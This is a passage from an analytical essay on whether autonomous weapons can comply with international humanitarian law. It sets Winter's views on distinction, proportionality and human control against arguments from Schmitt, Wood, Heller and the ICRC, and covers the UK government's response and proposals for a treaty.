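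The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is the one people can do least about in advance, because it concerns changes that happen after they decide to attack. If a bus stops beside the launcher, somebody watching the video can call off the strike. Without a video link, the weapon has to detect the bus and determine that the attack has become disproportionate, which means making every estimate in the example again. Planners can reduce the risk by limiting where and how long the weapon flies, since less can change in two minutes than in six hours, and by using it only in places without civilians.

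Article 57 places the duties to verify targets and to choose suitable means on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It also requires an attack to be stopped if it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful, but doesn't specify to whom this must be apparent. On a literal reading, a weapon too crude to detect a bus would never have to stop for one. The general duty to take constant care to spare civilians counts strongly against that reading, since an army could otherwise avoid having to stop attacks by using worse sensors.

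### The overall verdict

The 2022 abstract gives the same answer for all three rules: autonomous weapons could not yet comply, because of the limits of AI at the time, but might later. This is consistent with Winter's two earlier articles, although it is less optimistic about proportionality than the 2018 article was on its own. In 2018 he concluded that a machine could apply proportionality, but left the question of whether it could tell targets from civilians to another article. In that article, written in 2020, he concluded that it could not. An attack has to satisfy all three rules, so a weapon that fails on distinction breaks the law even if it assesses proportionality perfectly.

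Winter was still cautious about proportionality the following year. Newcastle Law School reports that he told the House of Lords committee of his doubts about AI's reasoning, including its ability to assess acceptable collateral damage. This is hard to reconcile with his 2018 article, in which he argued that a weapon needed no such reasoning as long as people had set the values. He may have come to think that applying those values on a battlefield takes more understanding than he had assumed.

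He also changed his emphasis on people's role. In his 2018 account, people would set the values and then let the machine work without them. In his evidence to the Lords, he called for meaningful human control over AI-enabled weapons. According to Newcastle Law School, this evidence contributed to the committee's recommendation that such control should last throughout a weapon's life. That could include choosing values before deployment, but it would presumably also cover the weapon's use in battle. If machines do come to follow the rules more rigorously than people, Winter will need a reason other than compliance with IHL for keeping people in control during battle.

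## Where other lawyers and institutions disagree

Some of the lawyers who reject Winter's conclusion rely on his evidence. Nathan Wood, who researches the ethics and laws of war at Hamburg University of Technology, lists Winter's 2020 article among works critical of autonomous weapons in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. He then cites the same article to show that machines can recognise an enemy uniform. Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, also uses Winter's findings on recognition. Both disagree with Winter mainly about what the law requires.

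### Weapons and their uses

Winter concluded in 2020 that deploying autonomous weapons would break the rule of distinction because machines lacked judgement. Michael Schmitt, then head of the international law department at the US Naval War College, had already challenged that kind of inference in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He was answering Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation that had called for a ban in November 2012, and accused it of confusing unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. Biological weapons, for example, are unlawful even against enemy troops, while a rifle is lawful even though someone can use it to murder a civilian.

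Schmitt's main example is the Scud missile, which Iraq fired during the Gulf War of 1990–91. It was too inaccurate to hit a particular military target in a city, so firing it at cities was unlawful. But Iraq could lawfully fire it at troops in open desert, so the missile itself was lawful. Schmitt argues that an autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers at all can likewise be lawful if its users send it only against, for example, tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes, and its range or programming keeps it there. He accepts that a weapon designed to attack people in cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not tell civilians from soldiers.

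The desert case shows that Winter's inference is too broad. In this case, a munition searches twenty square kilometres of empty desert for an hour and attacks anything with the heat and shape of a tank. If the commander has correctly established that there are no civilians in the area, the weapon doesn't have to look for them. If the target were an unmanned radar, the weapon would have no judgement to make about distinction. A tank has a crew, who may climb out and surrender, so some need for judgement remains. But a weapon that attacks only tanks will not attack the crew once they have walked away.

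A weapon that attacks people would be much harder to defend legally, even in the same desert. Keeping civilians out of the area does not protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC argues that using weapons that cannot recognise such soldiers, particularly in swarms, could violate the ban on denying quarter. Denying quarter means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Winter's finding therefore still applies to weapons that target people, even where there are no civilians.

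Wood also defends some uses of imperfect weapons among civilians. In his example, an enemy command centre in a city contains mostly soldiers, but also five to ten civilians such as cleaners and secretaries. He assumes that destroying it would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send an armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone would probably kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, since a bomb cannot distinguish between people at all. The duty to minimise civilian harm would then require the attacker to choose the drone.

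Whether he is right depends on what counts as an attack. Wood argues that the commander attacks the command centre and the drone only carries out a process, so the cleaner's death is incidental harm, as it would be if the bomb had killed her. The ICRC holds that an attack occurs each time a weapon selects and engages a person or object, and that the attack begins when someone activates the weapon. On that view, the commander has attacked the cleaner.

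The same disagreement applies to weapons that target vehicles. Wood thinks an anti-tank weapon that might mistake construction vehicles for tanks could still be lawful to use if the military need were great enough. The ICRC would call an attack with such a weapon indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes.

Winter's approach is closer to the ICRC's, because he asks whether the weapon can judge each person it might attack. In Wood's example, though, more civilians die if the commander follows this approach, rejects the drone and drops the bomb. A real commander might have a third option, such as waiting until the cleaners have gone home.

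A weapon without judgement could also comply by holding its fire. Wood suggests that in a civil war where fighters wear no uniforms, a cautious program would treat everyone as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence that they were taking part in the fighting. It would never shoot the woman on the balcony, even if she were directing artillery. The army would miss some lawful targets, but the principle of distinction does not require it to attack them all.

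This is a good answer to Winter's worry about civilians, but it works less well for uniformed soldiers, whom an attacker may normally shoot unless they are hors de combat. Wood and Heller reply that the law protects soldiers who "clearly" express an intention to surrender, so a machine only needs to recognise certain gestures, not work out what a soldier is thinking. But states don't agree on what every gesture means. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. A machine could be programmed to hold its fire either way, but a badly wounded soldier may be unable to signal at all.

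### Who has to judge

Winter asks whether machines can judge well enough to comply with IHL. The ICRC argues that good machine judgement would not be enough, because IHL requires the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to determine whether it is lawful, and they cannot delegate this to a machine. Article 57 supports this reading because it addresses the people who plan an attack. The position also has political support. In 2019 the UN's Group of Governmental Experts affirmed that "human judgement is essential" to using these weapons lawfully, and 70 states made a similar statement at the General Assembly in 2022.

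People who launch an autonomous weapon do not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC therefore requires them to assess every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for any changes they could reasonably foresee. They can do this only if the number of possible outcomes is small.

That is why the ICRC would confine these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A submarine with a known sonar signature will still be a military target an hour after the weapon is launched. An ordinary truck that soldiers have borrowed is a target only while they are using it, and fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape. The ICRC adds that an army may sometimes have to use a different weapon if one is available that would let a person intervene before the strike.

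This approach is more lenient than Winter's test towards simple weapons and stricter towards sophisticated ones. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles needs no judgement of its own, because its crew can judge beforehand that anything approaching at a missile's speed is a threat. But a future machine that recognised surrender better than any soldier would still need a commander to assess its possible strikes in advance.

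Winter could reply that the commander judges too early. A commander who launches a weapon at noon has to predict what the street will look like at two o'clock, while the weapon's sensors can observe it at that time. If the radio link fails, a machine with good judgement might protect civilians better than the commander's prediction. Jensen reads article 57 as allowing an autonomous system to complete the required analysis, which is compatible with this argument. The ICRC allows technical features to count when an army chooses between autonomous weapons, but denies that these features alone satisfy the duty to take precautions.

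The ICRC also claims that weapons working from generalised target profiles cannot reliably interpret context. Better AI could make this technical claim out of date, as Winter expects, but the legal claim that people must make the decision does not depend on how capable the AI is.

Wood agrees that only people have duties under IHL, but draws a more permissive conclusion. Wood argues that since the law never required weapons to distinguish, commanders only need to know their weapons well enough for the mission. A known error rate can therefore be acceptable, as with the drone in the command centre. The ICRC doubts that commanders can control weapons, such as complex swarms, whose behaviour they can predict only as a set of probabilities. Commanders already rely on probabilities when they fire artillery, but a stray shell lands near its target, while a drone that mistakes mops for rifles may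 kill a cleaner anywhere it searches.

### Perfect compliance or human performance

Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that autonomous weapons should be judged against how well human soldiers comply with the law. If soldiers often break the rules too, it may be unfair to require machines to follow them perfectly. Once machines do at least as well as soldiers, he thinks, the only objections left are those that don't depend on consequences, such as the claim that killing by machine violates human dignity.

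Soldiers make serious mistakes when identifying targets. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, report that misidentification caused nearly half of civilian casualties during the war in Afghanistan. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost. Noise, heat, fear and lack of sleep all impair people's decisions. In one experiment, people who were holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns too.

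One incident in Afghanistan combined several of these errors. American soldiers saw a group of women and girls cutting grass in an area from which Americans had been attacked before. The women were carrying the grass in their headscarves, so the soldiers took them for men. The soldiers also mistook the women's sickles for guns, and they killed one of the group and injured four. Trabucco and Heller suggest that a machine would be less likely to make such mistakes, because it has no fear and does not expect to see an enemy.

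Better information does not always help people under stress. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. As Schmitt recounts, the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Heller describes an experiment in which trained naval officers assessed incoming aircraft in six simulated scenarios. They tended to favour information that supported their conclusions, and experienced officers were as biased as trainees.

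These figures show that soldiers make serious mistakes, but not that machines would make fewer. The casualty figure of nearly half is a share of the harm, so it doesn't measure how often soldiers misidentify the people they see. The figure of 27 vehicles out of 35 is high partly because the Iraqis destroyed so few. For machines, Trabucco and Heller cite PatScan, a weapon detector that Winter also cites, which identifies weapons with nearly 95% accuracy as people pass through a doorway or turnstile. They call their comparison "impressionistic" and propose testing soldiers and machines on each mental task that a rule requires.

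Winter can accept the human standard and still conclude that machines fail it. Trabucco and Heller quote his 2022 article as finding that machine judgement "still appears to be lagging behind that of humans". They reply that soldiers are not necessarily good at judgement either. But Heller concedes one of Human Rights Watch's examples, in which a frightened mother runs after children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. He accepts that a human would be better at recognising that the children were playing if the guns looked real and nobody shouted anything that revealed it was a game.

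The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them, so it does not require perfection, and an honest and reasonable mistake may be lawful. It does not set average human performance as the standard either, so a soldier who knowingly shoots a man with his hands up cannot defend himself by saying that other soldiers do worse. Comparing weapons matters most under the duty to choose means that minimise civilian harm. Trabucco and Heller infer from this duty that armies with more reliable autonomous weapons would have to use them. But armies would need to know which tasks the weapons were more reliable at, because a machine could make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall and still kill more people who were trying to surrender.

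Heller is more sceptical than Winter about machines' ability to calculate proportionality. He quotes Winter's 2022 article, which repeats Winter's 2018 proposal to measure both civilian harm and military gain in lives and injuries. Heller objects that the harm and the gain are often too different to compare this way, for example when an attack would destroy both vital civilian infrastructure and a tank with four soldiers in it. He also doubts that people make such comparisons any better, which weakens the case for preferring soldiers to machines but doesn't answer his objection to Winter's method.

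### Control in battle or certification beforehand

Heller's low opinion of human judgement also leads him to reject meaningful human control, which Winter recommended to the House of Lords. People who supervise machines tend to trust them too much, and more so as the machines become more reliable. They may trust a machine too little after a warning that it may be wrong. They also cannot stay fully alert for hours in case the weapon selects a target. Heller expects fast weapons and swarms to make real control impossible.

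He prefers "meaningful human certification", an idea he takes from M. L. Cummings. Before the battle, people would select a lawful target or class of targets and confirm that the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers. They would have time to think and would not be under fire. This is very close to Winter's 2018 argument for setting the values of civilian and military lives in advance. It has the same weakness, because people who certified a weapon last month cannot see a bus stopping beside its target today. The ICRC wants both an assessment before launch and a person who can intervene afterwards, although Heller's evidence suggests that such intervention will often fail.

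### Existing law or a new treaty

In 2020 Winter thought applying existing law was the most viable way to regulate autonomous weapons, but his evidence to a House of Lords committee put more weight on new standards. Newcastle Law School says he stressed the need for global standards, and that his evidence contributed to recommendations that Britain lead international efforts to regulate AI in warfare and adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. This account probably overstates his influence, because he was one of many contributors. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with Caution* (2023) reports that the committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions.

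The date of Winter's oral evidence is also doubtful. Newcastle Law School places it in February 2023, but Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, reports that the committee started taking evidence in March. According to Computer Weekly's *Lords AI weapons committee holds first evidence session*, the committee was established on 31 January. Winter may have spoken at a private meeting before the hearings began, or the school may have the wrong month. The school also says he gave written evidence, in which he emphasised meaningful human control.

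In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the UK government accepted some of the committee's principles but little that would have constrained it. It refused to adopt any official definition of an autonomous weapon. The committee's proposed definition of a fully autonomous system was close to the American one, but covered only lethal force. Ministers feared that campaigners would use such a definition as the starting point for a ban. They also objected that it would cover weapons capable of acting autonomously even if their users never allowed it. In their view, existing law already prohibited the irresponsible uses that worried the committee.

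The British government has committed itself to meaningful human control throughout a weapon's life, but it defines this flexibly. It counts testing, training and setting a system's limits as human involvement, alongside monitoring during use. It also expects to allow more autonomy at sea or in fast air defence than in a complicated city. A weapon could therefore meet the British standard in some settings without anyone approving, or perhaps even watching, the individual strike. Winter and the government may not agree about how much control a person needs in battle, although both use the phrase "meaningful human control".

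The ICRC thinks existing law rules out many autonomous weapons, but it wants a treaty because states disagree about what that law requires. The treaty would ban all autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and for a limited time and over a limited area. A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off or, where necessary, they would have to destroy or disable themselves.

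Landmines are the ICRC's closest precedent for autonomous weapons, since they also strike without a human decision at the time. States restricted them in 1980, tightened the restrictions in 1996 and agreed on a treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 1997. The ICRC credits that treaty with a vast fall in the number of victims. Trabucco and Heller call its success "something of a pyrrhic victory", because nearly every state that had made, traded or used the mines rejected a categorical ban or stayed outside the treaty. They expect the states developing autonomous weapons to do the same.

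Winter's reasoning supports only part of the ICRC's proposal. If machines cannot yet recognise surrender reliably, there is a good case for barring them from targeting people now. But Winter expects this obstacle to disappear, and a permanent ban would remain in force afterwards. A temporary ban, or a treaty that states had to review every few years, would fit his argument better. The ICRC answers that bans work best before armies have the weapons, as with the blinding lasers that states prohibited in 1995.

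A treaty would do little without the states that are developing the weapons. When Trabucco and Heller wrote, nearly 70 states supported a ban, but Israel, Russia, China, the United States and Britain, which they name as the most active developers, had refused to. The ICRC warns that unless states agree on binding rules soon, it may become difficult to reverse how armies develop and use these weapons. Until then, armies that want to use autonomous weapons will have to comply with the existing rules that Winter applied.
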